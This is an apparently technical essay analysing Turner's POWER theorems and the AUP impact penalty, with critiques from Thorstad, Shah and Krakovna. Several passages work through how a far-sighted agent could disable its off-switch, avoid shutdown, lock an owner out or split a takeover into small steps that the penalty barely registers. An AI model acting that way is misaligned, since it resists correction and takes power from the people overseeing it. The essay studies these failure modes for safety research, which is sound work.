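In a 20-step corridor that leads to a room with 1,000 outcomes, an agent with γ = 0.9 has a POWER of 0.56 at the entrance and almost 1 at the end, so it gains a lot on the way. At γ = 0.996, its POWER is already 0.96 at the entrance. In the limit γ = 1, Turner proves that an agent can't expect any action to raise its POWER, because its POWER already includes everything it could later obtain.

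AUP has the same weakness. If a strong planner can see how to take over the factory at any time, its auxiliary Q-values already include most of the benefit. Taking over then changes those values very little, as disabling the off-switch did in the one-step comparison.

### Why most reward functions favor open options

POWER is always defined relative to a particular distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues also wanted to make claims about goals in general, so they needed a way to compare an agent's options in different states.

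They describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under that policy. The visit distributions available from a state are the agent's options there. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into one in the larger. Options that aren't uniquely best for any reward usually don't matter. In the two-state rooms, the room where the agent can stay in either state contains a copy of the room where it can stay in only one.

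"Most" also has a technical meaning. Any distribution of rewards has a set of versions, made by reshuffling which states get which rewards in every possible way. A claim holds for most distributions if, in every such set, at least as many versions support it as support its opposite. Turner and colleagues prove the following claims in this sense.

| Claim that holds for most distributions | Symmetry condition | Discount factor |
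|---|---|---|
| State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ | The options from s contain a copy of those from s′ | Any |
| Action a leads to at least as much POWER as action a′ | The options after a contain a copy of those after a′, and the agent can't return to its present state after a′ | Any |
| Action a is at least as likely to be optimal as action a′ | The same copy condition, and the agent can reach the states behind a and a′ only by taking one of those actions | Any |
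| The agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger of two sets of final states or cycles | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and the options in these sets share no states with the agent's other long-run options | Limit of 1 |

To apply the last result to shutdown, suppose an agent that maximizes its average reward can choose to stay forever in any one of 100 states, all with different rewards, and one of them is shutdown. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 1% of the ways to reshuffle the rewards among these states. In the other 99%, the agent does better to stay on.

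These conditions are hard to meet exactly. Turner notes that the results holding for any discount factor require symmetries found in few environments, and that irregular chance events can break even the looser symmetry in the last row. The theorems also assume a finite, fully observable world and describe optimal behavior. The thesis extends the argument to many non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing their parameters can lead them to different outcomes.

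An action can raise POWER even if most goals would be better served by avoiding it. POWER averages over goals, so an action can raise it by helping a few goals enormously while slightly hindering the rest. Turner's thesis includes an environment where gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem about states holds for most ways of reshuffling a reward distribution across states, but for the random auxiliary rewards in the 2019 gridworld experiments it always holds. Those experiments drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution, so reshuffling the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A state whose options contain a copy of another state's options therefore always has at least as much POWER as that other state. Structured rewards have no such guarantee. Reshuffling the output of a SafeLife encoder gives a different reward, and although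 most of these reshuffled rewards favor keeping options open, the encoder's own output may not.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that the theorems support the fears people attach to them. He objects that they establish almost nothing about the designers of AI systems. The theorems show that many reshuffled versions of a good reward would be bad, but the practical question is which rewards designers will produce.

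Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure to get away with it. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture the further step to seizing resources from everyone else. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

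Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by reshuffling its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean they could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reshufflings that favor crime, without making crime more likely.

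Turner anticipates part of this in his thesis. He acknowledges that designers try to specify good rewards, and he extends the results to cases where only some rewards are plausible. That makes the count more relevant, but someone still has to establish which rewards are plausible for a given training method.

These objections largely don't apply to AUP. Its designers actually draw the random rewards from a known distribution. AUP uses these rewards as a measuring tool, so the measurement doesn't depend on whether a trained agent would ever pursue them.

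Another of Thorstad's examples does cause trouble for AUP. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of the other options, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to behavior and the argument about shutdown is no longer convincing.

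The second reply doesn't work for a penalty based on random rewards for individual states, because such a penalty treats every state as different. Suppose again that the agent can reach ten outcomes if it does nothing, and that Dreamland has 1,000 states. Entering Dreamland raises the agent's POWER from 0.909 to 0.999. The average absolute change is 0.090, compared with 0.424 for shutdown into a single state, though in both cases the agent will never do anything useful again. (This calculation is illustrative and isn't Thorstad's.) The penalty therefore depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states. They can base rewards on broader features, so that similar states get similar rewards, but then someone has to choose or learn the features.

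### Whose power the penalty protects

All these quantities describe the agent's abilities and not people's, so the case for AUP requires a reason to believe that limiting the agent's power will protect everyone else's power.

Turner's reason is the conjecture, proposed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is aligned in this sense if its optimal policies do what people want, however far-sighted the agent becomes. If the conjecture is right, designers could prevent most catastrophes by discouraging agents from gaining power, without specifying what people value.

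*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* allows exceptions. An unaligned goal is harmless if its optimal policy is to do nothing. A goal of harming people for its own sake has a catastrophic optimal policy whether or not power helps achieve it.

The conjecture is plausible because resources are limited. Turner's thesis compares the final states an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months to those it could reach with $1 million and two years. The second set should be much larger, so an agent would do better with more resources for most goals, and it would have to take many of those resources from people. Turner calls this argument informal and adds that researchers don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER takes power away from others. Gridworld experiments offer some support, since in the settings tested, two agents whose final goals did not conflict still tended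 on average to compete over which states were useful.

Even if power-seeking explains most catastrophes, removing it might not prevent them. A reader of the conjecture compared this to teleporting people to the moon. They would tend to die for lack of oxygen, but they might still die if they had some.

In a discussion with Victoria Krakovna, Turner suggested that power-seeking might be the main way a sufficiently intelligent system would cause harm. Such a system might realize that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and so avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it.

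Krakovna answered with a counterexample in which an AI tasked with developing a new virus in a synthetic biology laboratory accidentally lets it escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most or all life on Earth without the AI gaining any power. She observed that other feared disasters, such as accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, don't require anyone to take over the world either.

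Turner's argument is reasonable for vases, since people would still be there to object to the damage. It is weaker for a pandemic, which could kill the people who would otherwise respond.

An AUP agent with a strong world model might receive some penalty for causing the pandemic, because many auxiliary goals depend on people to supply electricity and spare parts. But Q-values are averages over possible outcomes. If a careless procedure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing the virus, and the release would wipe out all the agent's prospects, the penalty is about 0.001 of those prospects. With λ = 0.67, this reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.001. At most, the penalty reflects the loss of everything the agent could have achieved, and it has no term for what everyone else would lose.

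Rohin Shah, a co-author of the POWER paper, raised a more general problem in the same discussion. An event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, so preventing catastrophe means protecting that ability. AUP regulates the agent's ability to get something else, and Shah asked why this should protect people's ability to get what they want. The question was about a version of AUP that measures the agent's ability at its own task, but it applies to any auxiliary goals that differ from people's goals.

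Shah also set out one possible answer, which is that the agent's power links the two. While the agent has little power, people can pursue their own goals about as well as they could without it. Shah agreed that keeping an agent's power low would probably work, but doubted that the penalty would keep it low unless the penalty was strong enough to stop the agent from acting at all. Turner accepted that his equations for this version did not work as well as he had hoped, but still thought that a better formula might capture the idea.

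The link can fail if, for example, a robot locks its owner out of the workshop and keeps the key. The robot can still do everything it could before, including letting the owner back in, so its attainable utility for most goals is unchanged. But the owner can now use the workshop only if the robot allows it. AUP relies on people being able to correct the agent, and this owner may no longer be able to reach its off switch. A penalty based on survival would reflect the change if the robot predicted that the owner would otherwise have switched it off. If the owner had no such plans, the penalty would be close to zero.

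## Whether the penalty still tells actions apart

When the robot locked its owner out of the workshop, the penalty stayed close to zero because the robot could unlock the door at any time. Attainable utility includes whatever a good planner could get later, so an action changes it only by changing what the agent can get or how soon it can get it. A far-sighted planner loses little by waiting, so many of its actions, including some dangerous ones, have penalties close to zero.

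### How far apart two values can be

The 2020 SafeLife paper bounds how much attainable utility can differ between mutually reachable states. The bound's short proof shows which changes the penalty can miss.

For any auxiliary reward with values between 0 and 1, V(s) is that reward's attainable utility from state s. The agent can reach another state s′ from s in k steps with certainty.

1. An agent in s can go to s′ and act optimally from there. It earns at least 0 on the way, and everything it earns after arriving counts γ^k times as much as it would if the agent were there already. So V(s) ≥ γ^k × V(s′).
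2. Subtracting both sides from V(s′) gives V(s′) − V(s) ≤ (1 − γ^k) × V(s′).
3. No step earns more than 1, so V(s′) is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). Therefore V(s′) − V(s) ≤ (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).
4. If the agent can also get back from s′ to s in k steps, the same argument with the states swapped gives the same limit for V(s) − V(s′).

If one direction takes longer than the other, the longer trip sets the limit. The limit holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so designers can't avoid it by choosing their auxiliary rewards well. They can't tighten it in general either, because a reward function that gives 0 on the way and 1 per step at the destination reaches the limit exactly.

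The largest possible attainable utility is 1 / (1 − γ), so the limit is a fraction 1 − γ^k of that maximum. The table gives this fraction for three distances.

| Steps between the states | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.996 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 98% | 9.5% |

Better planning and a higher discount factor both shrink the differences in attainable utility. A planner that misses a short route overestimates the distance between two states, so it can compute a large difference where an optimal planner would compute a small one.

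### Which gains and losses register

The first three steps of the proof use only the route from s to s′, and the fourth uses only the route back. Gains and losses in ability are therefore limited under different conditions. An action can't raise the value of a goal by much if the agent could do nothing and still reach the better position soon afterwards, and it can't lower the value by much if the agent could soon get back to where doing nothing would have left it.

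The next table applies this to a robot in a factory. Each row uses a goal that gives 1 for every step the robot has the item in question and 0 otherwise, and the percentages are shares of the maximum attainable utility. (The items and the calculation are illustrative.)

| Action | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.996 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a master key that will still be on its hook later | 3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
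| Take a worn-out brush that is about to go into the furnace | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a wrench in a store, ten steps from having it again | 26% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Drop the wrench into the furnace | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The master key might open every door in the factory, but taking it now gains the robot only one step's reward, because the robot could take it one step later. The brush will be gone for good, even though nobody wants it. A far-sighted penalty therefore counts lost options, but it counts gained power mainly when doing nothing would have forfeited the chance to gain that power.

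The penalty stays small even if the agent splits a takeover into many small actions. If pausing for one step only delays the plan by one step, each action raises an auxiliary Q-value by at most (1 − γ) / γ of its no-op value. For a 100-step takeover with λ = 0.67, the penalties for these gains total at most 0.27 at γ = 0.996 and less than 0.007 at γ = 0.9999. By comparison, completing a task in the 2019 gridworlds earns a reward of 1. If the takeover also destroyed things along the way, AUP would still penalize those losses unless the agent could make up for them.

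It helps AUP that opportunities to take control often close, because people change the locks, repair the faulty software or switch the agent off. If an opportunity has a 1% chance of closing for good at each step, on average only 37% of its value is left after 100 idle steps. A comparison over that period would count the other 63% as a gain, while a comparison over a single step would count only about 1%. Long rollouts kept the agent from disabling its off-switch for the same reason, and a good model of people's behavior makes those rollouts more accurate.

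Unfortunately, the same calculation gives a large penalty for an opening that people are about to notice and almost none for one they will never notice. A strong world model helps the agent tell the two apart.

### Gains that depend on luck

The proof requires the agent to reach the better state with certainty, but many attempts to gain power could fail, such as a robot guessing the code to a safe. This matters less than one might expect, because the argument also applies to the attempt itself. If the robot can still make the same attempt after a pause, its prospects after the pause are at least γ times its prospects from trying now.

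Suppose the robot gets one guess to open the safe, with a 10% chance of success. An auxiliary goal is worth 100 if the guess succeeds and 20 if it fails, so its average value is 28. Pausing first lowers that to 0.996 × 28 = 27.9, so the penalty for guessing is the difference, about 0.1. If the guess succeeds, the goal's attainable utility rises from 28 to 100, but AUP never compares the moment before the guess with the moment after it. At the next step it compares acting with doing nothing, and in both cases the robot already has what was in the safe.

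Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for POWER that allows for chance. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it implies that

POWER now ≥ γ × (expected POWER after any one action)

An agent can't expect any action to raise its POWER by more than 1 − γ, even if a lucky outcome would raise it much more. Losses have no such limit, because the definition of POWER allows a different first action for each goal, while an actual agent has to pick one action and lose the options it rules out.

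Often the agent can also try again. If a failed guess costs the robot only one step, and each guess succeeds 10% of the time, the value of eventually getting into the safe is a fraction

0.1γ / (1 − 0.9γ)

of the value of being inside already. (This assumes a goal that gives no reward until then.) The shortfall is 24% at γ = 0.97, 3.9% at 0.996 and 0.1% at 0.9999, almost the same as for a certain route of ten steps. Turner proves in his thesis what happens in the limit γ = 1. If the agent has some chance of getting from every state to every other, however small, then all states have exactly the same POWER.

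A risky gain therefore registers under the same condition as a certain one. The agent has to stand to lose the opportunity by waiting.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

Rohin Shah reached a similar conclusion by considering the agent's beliefs. In the essays where Turner developed the idea behind AUP, an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they expect to be able to get what they want. Shah pointed out that an optimal agent in a predictable world never changes its expectations, because it knew from the start what it would do and what would follow. By this definition, nothing the agent does can have an impact on it.

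Turner agreed, and added that chance doesn't fix the definition. Individual outcomes can surprise an optimal agent, but if its probabilities are right, the good and bad surprises cancel on average. He wrote that the same is true of gaining power, since in a sense the agent "always had" the power and observers only come to realize it. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power," although he still thought the definition of power itself was correct. Shah suggested looking at worlds with several agents, where no agent can predict everything because the others are as complicated as it is.

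The argument applies fully only to the goal the agent is pursuing. An agent doesn't follow the best policy for its auxiliary goals, so its prospects for them can change even if it predicts everything correctly. Shah considered this the main attraction of AUP and called the auxiliary goals a good proxy for power, though one an agent could game.

Shah had gone further on a podcast, saying that the power of an agent with extremely good beliefs would never change, but took this back after Victoria Krakovna objected. If power means average attainable utility over many goals, an agent with perfect beliefs can still lose power by doing something irreversible. This correction is consistent with the proof above because the agent loses power.

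Krakovna also objected that Shah measures change from the previous moment. AUP measures it from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and that difference can be large without anyone being surprised. An agent that has always planned to dodge its shutdown has stable expectations, yet it would lose nearly everything by doing nothing. This is a good answer for shutdown, but it doesn't help with the master key, because there the robot would lose very little by doing nothing.

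### Potential power and actual power

Turner first replied to Shah that he had been defending the concept of penalizing gains in power, as people understand the word, rather than a formula. If an agent makes a fortune, people will say it has become more powerful, even if an ideal observer could have predicted the fortune from the start. Turner suggested that power in this sense concerns opportunities that are easy to exploit, meaning ones that a roughly human-level intelligence would notice and could use.

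Shah replied that the same move would let almost any instruction solve the problem. If designers could reliably reward actions that people intuitively find nice, that might make an agent safe too. Power seems easier than niceness to define without mentioning people. But to use that advantage, designers need the formal definition, and the argument about unchanging expectations applies to it. Turner later clarified that he was defending only the concept, and that its being right was only mild evidence that actual versions of AUP would work for a superintelligent agent.

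Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, distinguished an agent's potential power from its actual power. Potential power is all the power the agent could accumulate with its best strategy, and a very capable agent has an enormous amount of it from the start. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from turning it into actual power.

Attainable utility mostly measures potential power. The robot can open every door eventually, whether the key is on its hook or already in the robot's hand, so a far-sighted planner gives the two situations nearly the same value. The owner, however, cares a great deal about whether the robot can open the doors now or would first have to take the key.

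One way to detect the difference is to measure power with a weaker planner, one that wouldn't work out how to use the key until the robot was holding it. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that does this by replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about. They introduce it because ordinary POWER gives odd results when good options are hard to find. For example, a person could pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that they have the power to win the lottery.

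Their example is a world with five final states. If the agent goes left, it can easily choose between two of them. If it goes right, almost every action leads to the same final state. Two more are available, but each lies behind a single action among 10 to the power of 10^10. The table shows POWER for a far-sighted agent and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. (The policies are from their paper, and the figures follow from the n / (n + 1) rule.)

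| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent's POWER at the start rises from 1/2 to 5/6 as it learns, even though the world doesn't change. Going right also leaves the agent with more options than the other direction if it knows the hidden actions, but fewer if it doesn't.

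With a weaker planner in AUP's penalty, picking up the key would count as a large gain, as its owner would want. But a strong agent that went right would gain access to two outcomes that the weaker planner misses. Shah objected more generally that measuring with deliberately "dumber" beliefs wastes the agent's understanding of its environment, so how well the measurement works will vary a lot between environments. He had in mind an agent that measures its prospects as if it were going to stand still or act at random for a while and only then act optimally. A rollout of idle steps is a mild version of that.

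A planner of roughly human ability would match Turner's everyday sense of power and detect the kinds of power-seeking that people already recognize. But an agent that searches for high reward and low penalty would tend toward the kinds they miss.

Lowering the discount factor γ is another way to separate actual from potential power, because it makes the agent put more weight on what it can get soon. But it also makes delayed damage count less. If a goal gives 0 before a gain and 1 per step afterward, a gain that the agent can complete in k steps changes the goal's value by a share 1 − γ^k. If a goal gives 1 per step until a permanent loss that begins k steps from now, the loss changes its value by a share γ^k. These shares add up to 100% for the same k, so lowering γ increases the first and reduces the second by the same amount.

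| Delay of 100 steps | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.996 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain the agent could complete in that time | 95% | 33% | 1% |
| Permanent loss that begins after that time | 5% | 67% | 99% |

Designers could include each auxiliary goal twice, once with a low discount factor (γ) and once with a high one. Nobody appears to have tried this. The low-γ copies would register the robot taking control of the factory, but they would also bring back the heavy penalties for ordinary movement that Turner and colleagues saw at low values of γ.

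### More options, smaller differences

Penalties also shrink, independently of time, as the agent can reach more outcomes. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of n outcomes has a POWER of n / (n + 1). When n is large, the best available reward is already likely to be close to 1, so more outcomes add little. A tenfold increase from 2 outcomes to 20 raises POWER by 0.29, while one from a million to ten million raises it by 0.0000009.

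A strong planner in a rich world can already attain close to its maximum, so its actions differ little in measured power. Turner raised this problem in 2020, when he observed that even confining a superintelligence to a box would barely reduce what it could attain. He doubted that its measured power would ever change much unless someone switched it off. He also thought the last gains in power matter most, so the measure may be least sensitive to the most dangerous gains. In his view, an agent could perhaps go from half of its maximum to 90% by being more useful to its designers and taking simple security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking power away from people.

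This shrinkage adds to the effect of reachability. A tenfold increase in options would barely change the penalty even if the agent had only one chance to get it.

### Exact values and estimated values

Small penalties are not a problem in themselves. If every penalty falls to a hundredth of its previous size, designers can multiply the penalty weight λ by 100, and an agent whose value estimates are exact will make the same choices as before.

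Gains that the agent can take at any time shrink together as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For example, suppose an auxiliary goal currently gives the robot 0.5 per step. One action would permanently raise this to 0.6, another would permanently raise it to 1.0, and both remain available if the robot waits. Ignoring the discount on a single step, waiting one step forgoes 0.1 from the first action or 0.5 from the second. As shares of the maximum value, both gains shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, so the second stays five times as large as the first. If the values are exact, the penalty always ranks the two actions correctly.

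Estimation errors don't shrink with them. An estimate that is off by a fixed percentage is off by a larger amount when the total is larger, and the total grows as γ approaches 1. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the maximum value, which would be remarkably good for a learned model. (This is an illustrative calculation.)

| γ | Maximum value | Typical error | Chance of ranking the two gains wrongly |
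|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10 | 50% |

At γ = 0.9999, the agent does about as well at telling the actions apart as it would by guessing. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors along with the true differences. It also multiplies the false penalties that errors create for harmless actions, which average about 11 here, compared with true penalties of 0.1 and 0.5.

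Errors shared by the action and the no-op still cancel in the penalty. Planning every comparison with one model and the same random events would make more errors cancel than training a separate network for each auxiliary goal, as the SafeLife agents did. No published experiment has measured how much of the error would cancel this way in a rich environment.

Shrinkage is harder to correct when it affects only some actions. At γ = 0.9999, taking the master key changes the value of its goal by 0.01%, while a permanent loss of 1% of a goal's value still changes it by 1%. Using up the last of the robot's paint could easily cause a loss that large. Even with exact values, the penalty for using up the paint would then be 100 times the penalty for taking the key. Making λ 100 times larger would multiply both penalties by 100 without changing their order.

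### What rescaling can restore

Dividing by the no-op value, as the 2019 formula does, doesn't affect that order either, because the ratio between the two penalties stays the same. Without the division, the penalty for taking the key is at most one step's reward at any value of γ, while the penalty for a permanent loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With the division, the penalty for a permanent loss stays at a fixed share of the no-op value, and the penalty for taking the key falls toward zero.

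To change how actions compare, designers would have to stretch the scale near the top, so that going from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as going from 0.9 to 0.99. They could do this in the random rewards. If x is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then −ln(1 − x) is a number that is usually small but occasionally large, with no upper limit. The best of n such numbers averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

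which grows by about 2.3 whenever n grows tenfold. (Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, so designers would have to cap the numbers at some high value.)

The table compares the two kinds of reward for an agent that can settle in any of a million outcomes. It gives the average absolute change in attainable utility per step, ignoring travel time. (These are again illustrative calculations.)

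| What the action does to the million outcomes | Uniform rewards | Stretched rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Removes half of them | 0.0000010 | 0.69 |
| Replaces them with a million different ones | 0.0000010 | 1.39 |
| Adds nine million more | 0.0000009 | 2.30 |
| Leaves only one | 0.5 | 13.4 |

With uniform rewards, the first three actions are practically indistinguishable, and an agent whose errors exceeded one part in a million couldn't detect any of them. With stretched rewards, the agent's attainable utility is about 14.4 per step, so a change of 2.3 is 16% of the total, which even a fairly crude estimate would detect.

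But stretching the rewards also increases the penalty for harmless changes. When an agent foresees that walking across a room will change the weather, walking replaces a million outcomes with a million others. Uniform rewards made the penalty for such a swap negligible for an agent with many options. With stretched rewards, the penalty is twice that for destroying half the options and more than half that for multiplying them by ten. Stretching would therefore restore the penalty for gaining power, but also much of the penalty for doing anything at all.

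Stretching also doesn't affect gains that the agent could make at any time. The first two steps of the proof work for any non-negative reward, however large. If the robot could get the nine million extra outcomes ten steps later, getting them now changes its attainable utility by at most 0.1% at γ = 0.9999.

Turner proposed a different correction in 2020. It divides the penalty by how much the agent would lose by idling for a step, which shrinks along with the penalty. With exact values, this keeps the penalty for a readily available gain from vanishing as γ approaches 1, but with estimated values, it can mean dividing one small, uncertain difference by another.

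## Using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary reward

In 2020, Turner made four changes to AUP for very capable agents, including the division by the cost of idling. The most drastic change removes the separate auxiliary goals and uses the agent's ability at its own task instead. The resulting own-goal penalty applies when the agent becomes better able to do that task.

### Why a separate goal may not be enough

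Turner began with an agent whose only auxiliary goal was the survival reward. Agents usually gain power to serve their own goals. He worried that, whatever the proxy for power, a strong planner searching for high task reward and a low penalty might find a way to serve its goal that the proxy doesn't measure. A factory robot, for example, might work out how to make ten times as many widgets without changing how long it is likely to stay on. Its survival value would be unchanged, so it would incur no penalty for the gain in ability, though a weak planner might never find such a plan.

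When the auxiliary reward is the agent's own primary reward R, the two can't diverge. If the catastrophic convergence conjecture is right, catastrophes come mostly from agents that seek power, and the agent would seek power only to earn more R. Turner reasoned that if the agent is always penalized enough for becoming better at earning R, it loses its motive to seek power.

Turner also considered a possible loophole. The agent maximizes the penalized reward, not R, so it might become much better at earning the penalized reward while its ability to earn R barely changed. He answered that the penalty can only reduce reward, so from any state the agent can earn at most as much penalized reward as it could earn R. Limiting its ability to earn R therefore limits both, although he noted that its ability to earn penalized reward can still rise to that limit. But an agent that can restrict its own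 future options can keep the measured change small, and the own-goal variant does not fully avoid this problem.

The variant has practical advantages for an agent with a strong world model. Designers don't have to choose auxiliary goals. A planner with five actions would need only five searches per decision, compared with 150 if it had 30 auxiliary goals. The agent already needs good estimates for its own task, whereas estimates for auxiliary goals take extra work. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used 8 hours of GPU time for each run with a learned auxiliary reward, compared with 6 for PPO without a penalty.

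### Four revisions

The starting point is the 2019 formula with a single auxiliary reward:

Penalty = λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, no-op)| / Q_aux(s, no-op)

Turner's first revision replaces the auxiliary reward with the primary reward, R. From here on, Q and V are the Q-value and the attainable utility for R.

Penalty = λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

This creates a new problem. A Q-value includes the reward that the agent earns at once, so the agent now pays for every bit of reward it collects, even if the work leaves its abilities as they were. The next revision therefore leaves out immediate reward and compares only what the agent can attain afterwards. Writing V(after a) for the average attainable utility of the state that follows action a, the penalty becomes

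Penalty = λ × |V(after a) − V(after no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

An agent can now collect as much reward as it likes in a single step, as long as its ability to collect reward later stays the same. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if taking immediate reward is safe.

The divisor is still a problem for capable agents. Q(s, no-op) grows as an agent becomes more powerful, so the same gain in ability costs a powerful agent less. Turner replaced it with the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much the agent would lose by idling for one step:

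Penalty = λ × |V(after a) − V(after no-op)| / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

If idling loses nothing, the divisor is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent should then idle.

Finally, he dropped the penalty for decreases. The agent wants to earn R and has its own reasons not to damage its prospects. Mild policies also tend to lower the agent's attainable utility, because they pass up the best opportunities, and Turner didn't want to discourage them. Nor did he want to charge the agent for using up an opportunity that comes only once. The final formula is

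R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(V(after a) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Turner thought that almost any default action could now replace the no-op, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent. But when he later discussed a random default with a reader, he called it the sort of clever idea that has a hidden flaw.

### The final formula in a small factory

A hypothetical factory robot earns a reward of 1 for each widget and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. Its machine makes one widget per step. The robot could instead spend a step upgrading the machine, which would then make two widgets per step forever. It could also overload the machine, which would produce three widgets at once but permanently wreck the machine. Doing nothing for a step leaves everything as it is.

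After the upgrade, the robot can earn 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Its best plan now is to upgrade at once, so V(s) = 0.9 × 20 = 18. If it idles for a step first, it gets 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so the disadvantage of inaction is 1.8.

If the robot makes a widget, its prospects are 18, the same as if it had idled, so the penalty is zero. Upgrading raises its prospects from 18 to 20, so the penalty is λ × 2 / 1.8 = 1.11λ. Overloading the machine lowers them to zero, but the final formula doesn't penalize decreases. The table gives the penalty after each revision, as a multiple of λ.

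| Action | Own reward as auxiliary | Immediate reward left out | Divided by disadvantage of inaction | Increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a widget | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upgrade the machine | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Overload the machine | 0.81 | 1.11 | 10 | 0 |

The last column is close to what Turner wanted. The robot gets no penalty for its ordinary work but does get one for increasing its capacity. It doesn't need a penalty to keep it from overloading the machine, because that would earn it a total of 3, while making widgets at the present rate earns 10.

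The penalty doesn't yet stop the upgrade, though. The robot is penalized 1.11λ once and then receives reward from the better machine forever, for a total of 18 − 1.11λ. It prefers its present output only if λ is above 7.2.

The size of the upgrade does not affect the penalty. If the improved machine made 100 widgets per step, the robot's prospects would rise from 900 to 1,000, the disadvantage of inaction would be 90, and the penalty would again be 1.11λ. The gain and the disadvantage of inaction are both 50 times as large, so their ratio stays the same.

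A commenter who distrusted the new divisor raised a related problem. If the best available move is extremely valuable, moves that are merely good incur little penalty. In the factory, suppose the robot can choose either upgrade and can still make the larger one after the smaller. Doubling the output first then incurs no penalty, because making two widgets per step now does not improve the position of a robot that could soon make 100. Turner replied that capping rewards at 1 might prevent the most extreme cases. He maintained that the other revisions follow directly from the idea of penalizing power, but conceded that he had found the divisor by looking for a rescaling that seemed to keep making sense.

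### What the off-switch test measured

Turner tested the final formula in Correction, the off-switch gridworld. The agent accepted shutdown whenever λ was above 0.125, while the original model-free agent needed λ above 1.

This looks like a large improvement, and it comes from the new divisor. At γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is only about 0.004λ under the old scaling, because the agent could still disable it one step later. Dividing by the disadvantage of inaction raises the penalty to about 1.004λ.

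But the agent pays the same price for ordinary steps. Rohin Shah worked out what the final formula does in a predictable world where reward depends only on the state. There, an action affects only later rewards, so the disadvantage of inaction is γ times the difference between the best next state and the one that follows the no-op:

V(s) − Q(s, no-op) = γ × (V(after best action) − V(after no-op))

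The difference in brackets is also the numerator of the penalty, so the two cancel. Whenever the agent takes its best action, and that action beats doing nothing, the penalty is exactly λ / γ, whether the action disables an off-switch, conquers a country or crosses a room.

This gives a simple explanation of the 0.125 threshold. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of about λ for each useful step before the last. The last step isn't penalized because it ends the episode and so reduces the agent's prospects. If the route includes eight penalized steps, one of which is disabling the switch, the total is about 1 − 8λ, which is negative when λ is above 0.125. This calculation is illustrative and not a published result, but it implies that the same agent would refuse to walk to an equally distant goal in a room without an off-switch. It fits Turner's remark that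 the penalty came from following the best policy before reaching the goal.

The Correction test couldn't have revealed this, because the right behavior there is to be shut down with the task unfinished, so an agent penalized too heavily to do anything also passes. Krakovna objected that one shutdown gridworld was far too little evidence and proposed also testing whether the agent could do something useful.

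Shah concluded more broadly from the algebra that the agent can never switch to its best policy for good, whatever the task. Shah calculated that the penalties add up to infinity, but left out discounting. With discounting, the total penalty for following the best policy from the start is λ / (γ(1 − γ)). The conclusion still holds when the penalty weight λ is large enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is above γ, idling forever scores higher than following the best policy forever, even if that policy gains no power over anyone.

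The odd divisor is not the only cause. Shah also tried a version without it, in a predictable world where doing nothing really changes nothing. For plans whose steps are never worse than idling, the penalty then has the same effect as replacing the reward for each state, R(s), with

R(s) − λ × ((1 − γ) / γ) × V(s)

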